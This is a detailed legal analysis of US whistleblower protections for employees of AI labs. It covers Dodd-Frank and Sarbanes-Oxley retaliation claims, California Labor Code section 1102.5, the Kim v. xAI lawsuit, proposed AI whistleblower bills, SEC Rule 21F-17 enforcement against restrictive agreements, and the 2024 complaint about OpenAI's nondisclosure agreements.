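Section 21F(h) of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78u–6(h)) almost certainly protects whistleblowers at private AI labs. Under it, "no employer" may dismiss, demote, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower, and it does not mention stock exchanges or registered securities. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, covers only public companies and those with ties to one. Congress amended section 806 in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also created section 21F, so it knew of the narrower wording and chose not to copy it.

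Few court decisions have depended on whether private firms count as employers under the ban on retaliation, but the SEC has treated them as employers. Its first retaliation case, in 2014, was against Paradigm Capital Management, a privately owned investment adviser in Albany, New York. After Paradigm's head trader told the SEC about improper trades, the firm took away his supervisory duties and gave him compliance work. It paid $2.2 million to settle charges over the trades and the retaliation. The precedent is limited because no judge tested it and because investment advisers, unlike AI labs, register with the SEC.

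In *Egan v. TradingScreen* (2011), Egan, a sales executive at a private software company, reported internally that its chief executive was diverting business to another firm he owned. The independent directors hired lawyers to investigate, and the chief executive fired Egan. A federal judge in New York dismissed Egan's Dodd-Frank claim because he had not adequately alleged that anyone passed his information to the SEC. The judge did not treat the company's private status as a bar to the claim.

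A private lab could still argue that Congress meant only firms the SEC regulates. But the lab would be asking a court to add a limit that is not in the text, and the Supreme Court has read this section very literally.

### Why an internal report is not enough

That literal reading comes from *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a listed company that owns data centres, told senior managers about possible securities violations, and the company fired him. According to MTSU's encyclopaedia entry *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he did not go to the SEC, although nothing prevented him. He also did not bring a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley and relied on Dodd-Frank instead.

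Section 21F defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission". Somers relied on a later clause, which forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including reports to a supervisor. The SEC shared his reading and had adopted it in a 2011 rule. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the later clause protects only people who meet the definition. Covington's *In Digital Realty the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) quotes her description of the programme's "core objective" as getting people who know of violations "to tell the SEC".

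The government had objected that lawyers and auditors often have to report problems internally first. Ginsburg answered that they would gain protection as soon as they also told the SEC. Someone fired after telling her manager but before telling the SEC would not have that protection. National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post-Digital Realty* notes that about 85 percent of SEC award recipients by then had first raised their concerns internally.

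### What Rule 21F-2 requires

The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) changed the agency's rule to match the decision. To qualify for protection under Rule 21F-2, an employee must report information to the SEC in writing before the retaliation, and reasonably believe that the information relates to a possible securities violation. The lab must also have retaliated against her for a lawful act that concerns the same subject as her report.

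An employee doesn't have to meet the conditions for a reward to be protected, so an email to SEC staff could protect her job even if she never files Form TCR, but a phone call could not.

Suppose the engineer emails her manager about the false slide on 2 March, writes to the SEC on 20 March, and is fired by the lab on 5 April. She has met the deadline, and the rule does not require her to write to the SEC before emailing her manager. If the lab had moved her out of biological testing on 10 March, she would have no Dodd-Frank claim over the transfer, but she might still have one over the dismissal.

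Another problem can arise if a private lab fires the engineer for emailing her manager, without knowing that she also wrote to the SEC. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court said that someone who reports both internally and to the SEC can sue even if the employer knew only about the internal report. But the clause behind that statement covers disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley or certain other laws require or protect, and section 806 does not protect an internal report at a private lab. The lab could therefore argue that the email was not a protected act.

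She could reply that Rule 21F-2 covers lawful acts "in connection with" reporting to the SEC, and that she emailed her manager partly to confirm the test dates for her report. No leading decision settles whether the rule covers such an email. Her claim is much stronger if she can show that the lab knew or suspected that she had gone to the SEC, so reporting anonymously makes retaliation harder to prove, though it also makes the lab less likely to retaliate.

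Even then, the employee may face a harder test of causation than under Sarbanes-Oxley, where she need only show that her report contributed to the decision. Section 21F(h) uses the words "because of" instead of the contributing-factor test. In some other employment laws, the Supreme Court has read those words to require the employee to show that she would have kept her job if she had not spoken up.

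### Double back pay and a longer deadline

An employee who wins under Dodd-Frank gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. If the engineer lost $300,000 in salary over two years, she would receive $600,000 before interest. If $1.5 million of her shares would also have vested in that time, the award would depend on whether a court counted them as pay. If it did, the doubled total would be $3.6 million before interest.

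Dodd-Frank doesn't list any other losses. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides for "special damages", which several appeals courts have read to include emotional distress. An employee of a public company who has written to the SEC may be able to sue under both laws, but can't recover the same loss twice.

An employee can take a Dodd-Frank claim to federal court without going through the Labor Department. The deadline is much longer than 180 days, but Congress drafted it badly. She may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the relevant facts, and in any case not more than ten years after the retaliation. If the six-year limit always applied, the ten-year limit would be pointless, so some lawyers think that an employee who discovers the facts late gets extra time. An employee who knows at once why the lab fired her can avoid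 this uncertainty by suing within three years. If the lab dismissed her on 1 March 2027, she would have until 1 March 2030.

### Arbitration and staff abroad

If an employee signed an arbitration agreement, the lab may be able to keep her Dodd-Frank retaliation claim out of court. Dodd-Frank voided arbitration clauses for claims under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but did not expressly do so for its own retaliation claims. Boris Khazin, who reviewed financial products for the broker TD Ameritrade, argued that Congress must have meant to protect both kinds of claim. In *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed and sent him to arbitration. The federal appeals court in New York reached the same result in *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019).

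An arbitrator can award the engineer the same double back pay as a judge. But arbitration hearings are usually private, so other employees and investors may never learn that a lab fired someone over a claim about testing. One arbitration claim came up in a lawsuit that xAI brought against OpenAI. OpenAI's court filing (OpenAI, 2025) mentions a former xAI finance employee who had complained of unlawful activity at the company in a demand for arbitration. OpenAI was defending itself against xAI, so its description is hardly neutral.

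Employees who work outside the United States probably can't use Dodd-Frank's retaliation claim. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a compliance officer for Siemens's healthcare business in China said the company had fired him for reporting suspected bribes to officials in North Korea and China. The federal appeals court in New York held that the retaliation provision, section 21F(h), does not apply abroad, and that listing shares in New York did not make Siemens's treatment of him a domestic matter. An engineer in an AI lab's London office probably couldn't sue under Dodd-Frank either, but she could still earn an SEC reward, and British law protects some disclosures about danger to health or safety.

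### What California adds

California law matters more than Dodd-Frank for the engineer who told only her manager. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code applies to private employers and protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is disclosing a violation of a state or federal law or regulation. She can report to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

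The lab could not defend itself by saying it already knew the tests were unfinished. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bartender complained to a nightclub owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. The California Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" something her employer already knows. Section 1102.5 also covers reports that employees make as part of their ordinary jobs, including reports by people employed to find problems with models.

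California's rules on proof also favour whistleblowers. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that the burdens of proof under section 1102.5 are much the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

Section 1102.5 also applies if an employer retaliates because it believes an employee may disclose something. If the lab finds a draft letter to the SEC on the engineer's laptop and fires her before she sends it, she has no Dodd-Frank claim, but California law should protect her.

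The main limit of California Labor Code section 1102.5 is that an engineer must reasonably suspect a violation of law. The law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw says the section also covers threats to public health or safety, but its wording is narrower. An engineer who says only that a model is dangerous would have to meet the terms of another law, such as SB 53. California law also offers little to people who work elsewhere. Texas, for example, has no general law protecting private-sector whistleblowers, and its courts mainly protect employees who refuse to commit a crime. Arbitration clauses can apply to California claims as well.

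### A crime without a lawsuit

Federal criminal law also forbids some retaliation by private employers. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), anyone who intentionally retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence can face up to ten years in prison. The section expressly covers interference with someone's job. If the engineer told an FBI agent about the slide and the lab's chief executive fired her in revenge, he could have committed a crime.

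An employee who suffers retaliation cannot sue under section 1513(e), because only federal prosecutors can enforce it, and they rarely do. It also covers only truthful information, whereas Dodd-Frank protects employees who make a reasonable mistake. Section 1513(e) can still help indirectly, because Dodd-Frank protects employees who have written to the SEC from retaliation for disclosures that section 1513(e) covers.

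A few employees have tried to use section 1513(e) through the federal racketeering law, which allows private lawsuits over a pattern of certain crimes. Michael DeGuelle, who worked in the tax department of S.C. Johnson, a private household-products company, said the company fired him for reporting tax fraud to federal authorities. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Chicago let his racketeering claim proceed. He lost two years later because a state court had already decided key facts against him. A single act of retaliation would not normally count as a pattern, so this route would rarely help an AI engineer.

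### Five people the engineer might tell

The table applies if the engineer works in California, tells only the person in the first column, clearly describes the false statement made to investors, and loses her job for doing so.

| Whom she told | Private lab, federal law | Public company, federal law | California law, either company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | No claim | Sarbanes-Oxley | Section 1102.5 |
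| The SEC, in writing | Dodd-Frank | Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley | Section 1102.5 |
| A journalist | No claim | No claim | No claim under section 1102.5 |
| The board | No claim | Probably Sarbanes-Oxley | Probably section 1102.5 |
| An outside evaluator | No claim | Probably none | Probably none |

A board can investigate misconduct and overrule the engineer's managers, so a court would probably accept it as a recipient under both Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5. An outside evaluator usually has no authority over the lab's staff, so it probably would not qualify, with two likely exceptions. Sarbanes-Oxley could apply if a public company hired the evaluator to investigate misconduct. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, so it could apply if the evaluator is a government body, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

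An engineer who speaks to a journalist might still have a claim under California law if the lab fires her because it fears she will go to the authorities next. It would be difficult to separate that motive from anger about the story.

### The lawsuit against xAI

On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, under California law over his dismissal. Kim had joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and later led its research tools. According to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, he began complaining in December 2024 that the company put too few resources into safety. The next month he warned that its chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological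 risks.

Kim says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed these concerns and called AI safety "useless". In August, Kim sent the legal department a report on Grok's discrimination against some racial groups. On Friday 12 September, he updated Elon Musk on the project. The following Monday, shortly before a planned presentation to the company's leaders, Ba told him it was "not working out" and fired him.

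Kim's complaint relies entirely on California law. It pleads retaliation under sections 1102.5(b) and 98.6(a) of the Labor Code, wrongful discharge, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith. As part of the last claim, Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. Section 98.6 could be especially useful to him because it creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report.

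Kim does not plead a federal retaliation claim. xAI was private when it fired him, and the complaint describes only internal reports, so he appears to have had no claim under either Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank.

Kim therefore has to connect his safety concerns to laws that xAI might have broken. The complaint cites a federal ban on giving out information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but that ban applies only if the speaker knows that the recipient plans a violent crime. It also cites section 11549.63 of California's Government Code, which says that nobody "should be discriminated against" by AI systems. xAI could argue that this states a policy, not a duty that a company can violate. Kim has to show only that he had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, but even that is harder when a law fits the facts loosely.

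Kim's strongest argument may be the one closest to the engineer's case. He says he believed that xAI was misleading consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, which could violate California's consumer protection laws. The complaint also alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing that European law required, until Musk intervened. It does not allege that anyone lied to investors.

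xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. By early December, news coverage had not reported a formal answer from the companies or a ruling, so Kim's account remains untested. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

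SpaceX's listing came almost nine months too late to give him a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. His complaints were about weapons and discrimination, so even with an earlier listing he would have had much the same problem as Nielsen, the fire-safety manager who did not connect his concerns to shareholders.

### Two bills that would change the result

The SEC Whistleblower Reform Act, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced in March 2025, would largely reverse *Digital Realty*. It would extend Dodd-Frank's protection to employees who report a suspected securities violation to a supervisor or to someone at the company with authority to investigate. It would also stop employers from forcing these claims into arbitration and set deadlines for the SEC to decide on rewards. Section 21F(h) already covers any "employer", so the engineer who told only her manager would gain a federal claim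 even at a private lab.

Supporters of protecting internal reports can point to the 85 percent of award recipients who first reported to their own company. Protection would let a lab correct a false slide before investors put in money, and employees would not have to contact a federal agency just to protect their jobs.

Opponents can argue that section 21F(h) exists to bring information to the SEC, and that employees who can collect double back pay without telling the agency have less reason to report to it. The bill would also let employees of public companies avoid the much shorter Sarbanes-Oxley deadline by using Dodd-Frank for an internal complaint. An employer might then face a lawsuit years later over a conversation that nobody wrote down. A narrower bill could meet that objection by requiring internal reports to be in writing, as reports to the SEC already must be.

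The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go beyond securities law by protecting employees and contractors who report an AI-related violation of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could move to federal court if the department took too long. The lab could not force her into arbitration.

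The bill would help most when an employee has alarming evidence but cannot point to a false statement. Sayidali and colleagues argue that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who spoke out in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A new law would give someone in her position a federal claim and a way to obtain the company's records, though it would not establish which side was right.

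The main worry about the bill is that "substantial and specific danger" is vague, and AI researchers disagree deeply about which dangers are real. A lab could end up in court over ordinary technical disagreements. But Congress has used the same phrase for decades to protect federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court that hears many of those cases considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Those factors would be difficult to apply to a new AI model, though a judge would assess whether the employee's belief was reasonable, not whether the model was safe.

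The danger provision might not help the engineer, since she doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. She would do better to rely on the bill's provision on violations of federal law, because the lab may have committed securities fraud by misdescribing how it develops AI.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A similar bill to protect internal reports under Dodd-Frank had broad support in the House of Representatives, which passed it 410 to 12 in 2019, but the Senate never passed it.

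### Who remains exposed after the 2026 listings

The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have considerably narrowed the gap in Sarbanes-Oxley protection, and OpenAI is now the largest developer whose US staff lack it. Until OpenAI lists its shares, one of its San Francisco engineers who reports suspected fraud only to her manager has to rely mainly on section 1102.5. That section protects such reports strongly, so she is much better protected than the lack of a federal claim suggests.

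Someone doing the same job for a private lab in Texas would have little protection unless she wrote to the SEC before the lab retaliated against her. The same is true for employees of smaller AI start-ups. Most of these companies will never go public, and they may not have a legal or compliance department for employees to approach.

A stock exchange listing doesn't help staff abroad, since the two federal retaliation claims generally aren't available to them. It also does little for an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but has no reason to suspect fraud or another violation that Sarbanes-Oxley covers.

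Independent contractors are in a weak position too, because Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 both protect against retaliation in employment. An evaluation firm's employees have some protection if the firm fires them. But if a lab stops hiring the firm after an unwelcome report, the lab has not dismissed an employee, and the firm has no retaliation claim under any of these laws.

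## Rule 21F-17 and agreements that silence employees

Retaliation claims help an employee after a lab has punished her. SEC Rule 21F-17 applies earlier, when a contract or threat might keep her from contacting the agency. It protects any "individual", so it also covers contractors and outside evaluators, whom the retaliation laws mostly leave out.

### What the rule forbids

The rule took effect in August 2011. Under part (a), reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "no person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The only example in part (a) is enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

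The rule's phrase "no person" covers private companies and individual executives. In 2022 the SEC used the rule against David Hansen, a co-founder of NS8, a private company that sold fraud-detection software. An employee had warned him that NS8 was giving investors false customer data. Hansen helped cut off the employee's access to the company's computer systems, and he paid $97,523 to settle.

Hansen's case shows that "any action" covers more than contracts, but most cases are about contracts. The SEC treats an unlawful clause as a violation even if the company never enforces it.

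"Directly" means that a lab can't make employees go through its lawyers to contact the SEC. Professional rules often stop lawyers from talking to an opponent's staff without the consent of the opponent's lawyers, but part (b) of the rule lets SEC staff talk to an employee without that consent if the employee contacted them first.

The rule covers communications with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. A conversation about the false slide is covered, but one about how dangerous the model is would be covered only if the engineer connected the danger to something the lab told investors. Agreements that protect confidential communications between lawyers and clients are largely exempt.

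### Consent, rewards, confidentiality and settlements

KBR, an engineering company in Houston, had witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement agreeing not to discuss the interview or its subject without the law department's permission. The company warned that it could fire them if they did. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the agency knew of no one the statement had silenced and no attempt to enforce it. KBR had used the statement since before the rule existed. It still paid $130,000 and promised to contact US employees who had signed.

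An AI lab could easily repeat KBR's mistake. If the engineer complained about the unfinished tests, the lab's lawyers would probably interview her and ask her to keep the conversation confidential. They would break the rule if they told her to get their permission before discussing the interview with anyone and made no exception for the SEC.

In 2013 BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, revised its severance agreements so that departing employees could complain to the SEC but had to give up any money that resulted. The agreements, which about 160 people signed, also required employees to notify the legal department before disclosing confidential information that the law required them to disclose. The company paid $265,000, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016).

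A lawyer could have written BlueLinx's waiver without meaning to silence anyone. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2016) pointed out that employees could lawfully waive money from discrimination charges they brought to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. But that money compensates someone for an injury, whereas Congress created SEC rewards to persuade people to report violations.

Brink's, which transports cash, made new US employees promise not to give confidential information to any third party without written permission from an executive. The promise covered financial records and had no exception for the SEC. On 3 April 2015, two days after the KBR order, an outside lawyer emailed the company's legal departments about the case and recommended adding an exception. About a week later, one of those departments changed the agreement to charge anyone who broke it $75,000 plus legal fees,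 but did not add the exception.

Brink's hired 2,000 to 3,000 people a year on roughly these terms until April 2019. It paid $400,000, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022).

J.P. Morgan Securities used similar terms with its clients, asking some who received a credit or settlement above $1,000 to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement let them answer questions from the SEC but barred them from contacting the agency themselves. At least 362 clients signed between 2020 and July 2023, and the SEC (2024) imposed an $18 million penalty. A lab would break the rule in the same way if it settled with an investor on the condition that he never volunteer information to the SEC.

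### Monolith Resources, a private company

Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Lincoln, Nebraska, had no publicly traded shares. It had 236 employees, according to the law firm Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company*. Between February 2020 and March 2023, 22 departing employees signed Monolith's separation agreement, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2023).

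Monolith's agreement let employees take part in government investigations, but they gave up "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" that an agency might award, as quoted by National Law Review. Monolith might have argued that a whistleblower reward is neither damages nor relief. The SEC read the clause as a waiver of rewards and found that it discouraged people from reporting. The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) noted that the agreements didn't ban contact with the SEC or threaten anyone who made it, so the only violation was removing the financial incentive.

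SEC staff contacted Monolith in April 2023, shortly after the company had stopped using the agreements. Monolith updated its terms and told the former employees that they could accept rewards. It paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Jason Burt, the SEC's regional director in Denver, warned that "both private and public companies" must not discourage employees from talking to the agency (SEC, 2023).

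The SEC did not accuse Monolith of lying to its investors, so the lab in the example could break Rule 21F-17 with a bad severance agreement even if everything in its presentation were true.

Calitri's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* describes Monolith as the first private company, other than brokers and investment advisers, to be charged under the rule. However, the SEC had already sued Collector's Coffee, a private collectibles business, under the same rule over agreements with its investors rather than its employees.

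### An unlawful clause and a corrected version

Suppose the lab offers the engineer severance pay if she signs this:

> You will not disclose confidential information, including test results, to anyone outside the company without the legal department's written consent. You confirm that you have not complained about the company to any government agency. If an agency contacts you, you may answer its questions, but you give up any payment that results. If you breach this agreement, you must repay your severance.

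A corrected version, modelled partly on the wording Brink's agreed to adopt, might read:

> You will not disclose confidential information, including test results, to anyone outside the company without the legal department's written consent. But nothing in this agreement or any company policy stops you from reporting a possible violation of law to the SEC or another government agency, answering its questions or giving it documents. You don't need our permission and don't have to tell us. You may keep any reward. We will not reclaim your severance or seek damages because of such a report. You are also immune from trade secret claims if you disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

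| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| An exception for government agencies | "Anyone outside the company" includes the SEC |
| No need for permission or notice | The engineer would have to reveal herself to the lab as a whistleblower |
| No statement about past complaints | If she had already written to the SEC, she would have to lie, confess or give up her severance. The property company CBRE paid $375,000 in 2023 over a similar statement |
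| "Reporting" as well as answering questions | The SEC may not know there is anything to ask about |
| The right to keep a reward | A waiver breaks the rule even if she remains free to report |
| No repayment or damages | Few people would risk their severance to test whether the clause is lawful |
| A notice about trade secrets | It informs her of a separate federal immunity and preserves some of the lab's own remedies |

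The corrected clause still lets the lab protect its secrets. The engineer can't give the test results to a competitor or post them online.

### Journalists, safety institutes and small penalties

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. A lab does not break it by forbidding staff to talk to journalists, rival companies, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. California law partly fills that gap, because section 1102.5 forbids employers to adopt policies that stop staff from reporting suspected violations of law to any government agency. SB 53 also bans some contracts that would stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities.

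An employee can't sue a lab for breaking Rule 21F-17. Congress created a right to sue over retaliation but not over a restrictive contract, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that an agency's rule cannot create a right to sue that Congress did not create. An employee can use the rule to defend herself if the lab sues her for talking to the SEC, but one who doesn't know about the rule may obey an unlawful clause for years.

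Penalties also vary a great deal, even between similar clauses:

| Company | People who signed | Penalty | Penalty per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueLinx | About 160 | $265,000 | About $1,700 |
| Brink's | Roughly 8,000 to 12,000 | $400,000 | $33 to $50 |
| Monolith | 22 | $225,000 | About $10,200 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | At least 362 | $18 million | Up to about $49,700 |

J.P. Morgan is a huge firm that the SEC regulates directly, which may explain some of the difference. The hedge fund firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 over agreements with its own employees, so large penalties are possible in employment cases as well. But for a lab raising $2 billion, a penalty the size of Brink's would be 0.02 percent of the amount raised. Most of these penalties also fall below the $1 million threshold for a reward, so an employee who reports only an unlawful clause will usually receive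 no reward.

### Did the SEC have the power to make the rule?

The law firm Allen Matkins argues in *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* that the SEC probably lacked the authority to adopt Rule 21F-17. The firm notes that Congress forbade an "employer" to retaliate, while the rule forbids any "person" to "impede", a verb that appears nowhere in the statute. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the SEC could arguably charge an airline under the rule for cancelling a whistleblower's flight to a meeting with the agency.

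A federal judge in New York rejected a challenge of this kind in the Collector's Coffee case. In 2015 the company sold shares to investors who promised not to contact government agencies to prompt an investigation. In 2017 it settled with two investors on the condition that they not contact the SEC. It later sued an investor for talking to the SEC and told other investors about the lawsuit.

In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee Inc*, the company argued that the SEC could protect only employees. Marrero (2021) replied that Congress had defined a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the agency information, and had authorised the SEC to make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the whistleblower section. He also rejected a free speech objection, because a company has no First Amendment right to enforce a contract term that is "illegal, and therefore unenforceable".

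Four months later, in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc*, Marrero (2021) ruled for the SEC without a trial because the company admitted that the agreements and the lawsuit existed.

Marrero thought the statute was clear, so he did not rely on the doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024, which makes his ruling more durable than many from the same period. But other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and in *Digital Realty* the Supreme Court rejected the SEC's broad reading of the same section of the statute.

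Even if the rule is valid, the SEC may be applying it too broadly. A commentary on the KBR case, published on Mondaq, argued that an "action to impede" must have the purpose of impeding, and that the SEC had found no such purpose. In Hansen's case, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she didn't see how losing access to company computers had made it harder for the employee to contact the agency.

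The SEC answers that a clause can discourage employees whatever the company meant by it. This makes sense as policy, but the argument about purpose is serious, and no court has resolved it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) incorrectly states that every case under the rule has settled; Collector's Coffee was litigated. But that company had sued to enforce its agreement, so Judge Marrero did not have to decide whether an unenforced severance clause is enough to violate the rule. Most companies would rather settle for a few hundred thousand dollars than litigate that question.

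### What the engineer can hand over

The engineer will be more persuasive if she can show documents to the SEC, but most of them belong to the lab, and some may contain trade secrets.

Since 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The engineer could therefore send the SEC a test log that reveals how the lab evaluates its models. She would lose the immunity if she gave the log to a journalist, and would risk losing it if she kept a copy to use at a rival lab.

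Employers must include notice of this immunity in any contract with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy that gives the notice. A lab that omits the notice can still sue an employee who misuses its secrets, but it can't recover extra damages or its legal fees from her under the federal trade secrets law. An agreement that includes the notice still needs a general exception for communicating with the SEC. For a few months in 2018, some of Brink's agreements let employees give trade secrets to government agencies, but the SEC still counted that period as part of the violation.

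Section 1833(b) protects disclosure from liability under trade secret law. It does not excuse hacking into a system, and the lab could still sue the engineer for breaking her contract by copying files. She might also have to prove that she qualifies for this immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because there was not yet any evidence of how the employee meant to use the documents.

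Courts have been more sympathetic to employees who copy selectively. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee preparing a fraud case copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's data. The federal appeals court for California held her liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement. It did not decide whether whistleblowers can ever be excused for taking documents, because no such exception would cover her "vast and indiscriminate" copying.

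Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank in San Diego, copied documents about suspected wrongdoing and gave some to regulators. The bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge let him argue that the public interest in whistleblowing justified taking the documents, provided he had acted reasonably. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own case against the bank.

The engineer would therefore be much safer copying the slide and the eight pages of the test log that contradict it than downloading the whole testing folder. She would also be safer copying files she already uses at work than files she had to search for in another team's system. She could also lose the SEC reward if a court found that she had obtained information through a crime.

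Model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, are a much harder case. Someone who steals them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The weights also wouldn't prove that the lab skipped a test, so the engineer would struggle to show that she had disclosed them solely to report a violation. She can tell the SEC which model she means and let its staff decide whether they need more.

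Hazardous technical detail can be more relevant. If the lab had told investors that its model refuses every request for help with biological weapons, the best evidence against that claim might be a transcript of the model giving such help. The engineer could remove the dangerous steps, keep the date and the test result, and tell the SEC that a full version exists. The agency can then subpoena the transcript and have someone qualified examine it. The SEC has no obvious need to store instructions for making a pathogen, and hackers broke into its filing system in 2016. Some tests for nuclear risks involve classified information, which neither Rule 21F-17 nor the trade secret immunity authorises anyone to disclose.

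A lab might reasonably want to ban employees from sending model weights or hazardous protocols to anyone, including the SEC. But the wording Brink's accepted protects sharing "documents or other information" and makes no exception for dangerous material. No publicly known case has tested a narrow ban based on physical danger. A lab would have a better chance of defending such a ban if employees could still describe the material and tell the SEC where to find it.

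### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has brought cases under the rule in both years. In January 2025, days before its chair Gary Gensler left office, it penalised Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades using computer models. Two Sigma had required some departing employees to state that they had not complained to any government agency. The firm paid $90 million, but the case was mainly about its failure to fix known weaknesses in its models.

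The SEC's first case under the rule since Paul Atkins became chair in April 2025 came on 22 May 2026, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. About 148 departing employees had signed agreements that let them report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) sets the penalty at $148,000, or about $1,000 for each person who signed. The SEC did not know of any attempt to enforce the waiver or of anyone the waiver had deterred. Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver before SEC staff contacted the company.

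The law firm Pillsbury found it notable that the SEC brought the case without any apparent fraud or harm to investors. Covington lawyer Gerald Hodgkins argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the agency's current focus on fraud departs from decades of enforcing preventive rules. Rule 21F-17 is a preventive rule because a company can break it without deceiving anyone.

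Troutman Pepper Locke concluded from the Foot Locker case that protecting whistleblowers remains a priority for the SEC. One small settlement is weak evidence, especially as the conduct had ended nearly two years earlier. Debevoise's reading seems more accurate. According to Ervine (2026), in *SEC Enforcement*, the firm expects fewer cases but thinks SEC staff will still pursue language they see as clearly unlawful. No publicly known case under the rule has involved an AI lab, despite the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements.

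In May 2026 the SEC also dropped its longstanding policy of barring companies that settle from publicly denying the charges, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). A lab could now pay a penalty over its severance agreements and then tell its staff that the agreements were lawful.

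## The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements

The complaint against OpenAI is the best-known attempt to use SEC rules on behalf of AI employees worried about safety. It concerned OpenAI's staff contracts and became public only because whistleblowers also sent a senator a letter about it.

### From exit papers to a Senate letter

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. She wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

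OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, including papers with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. In *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz (2024) found it implausible that the executives hadn't known, and noted that OpenAI was still using this kind of language on 29 April, two months after it said it had noticed the problem.

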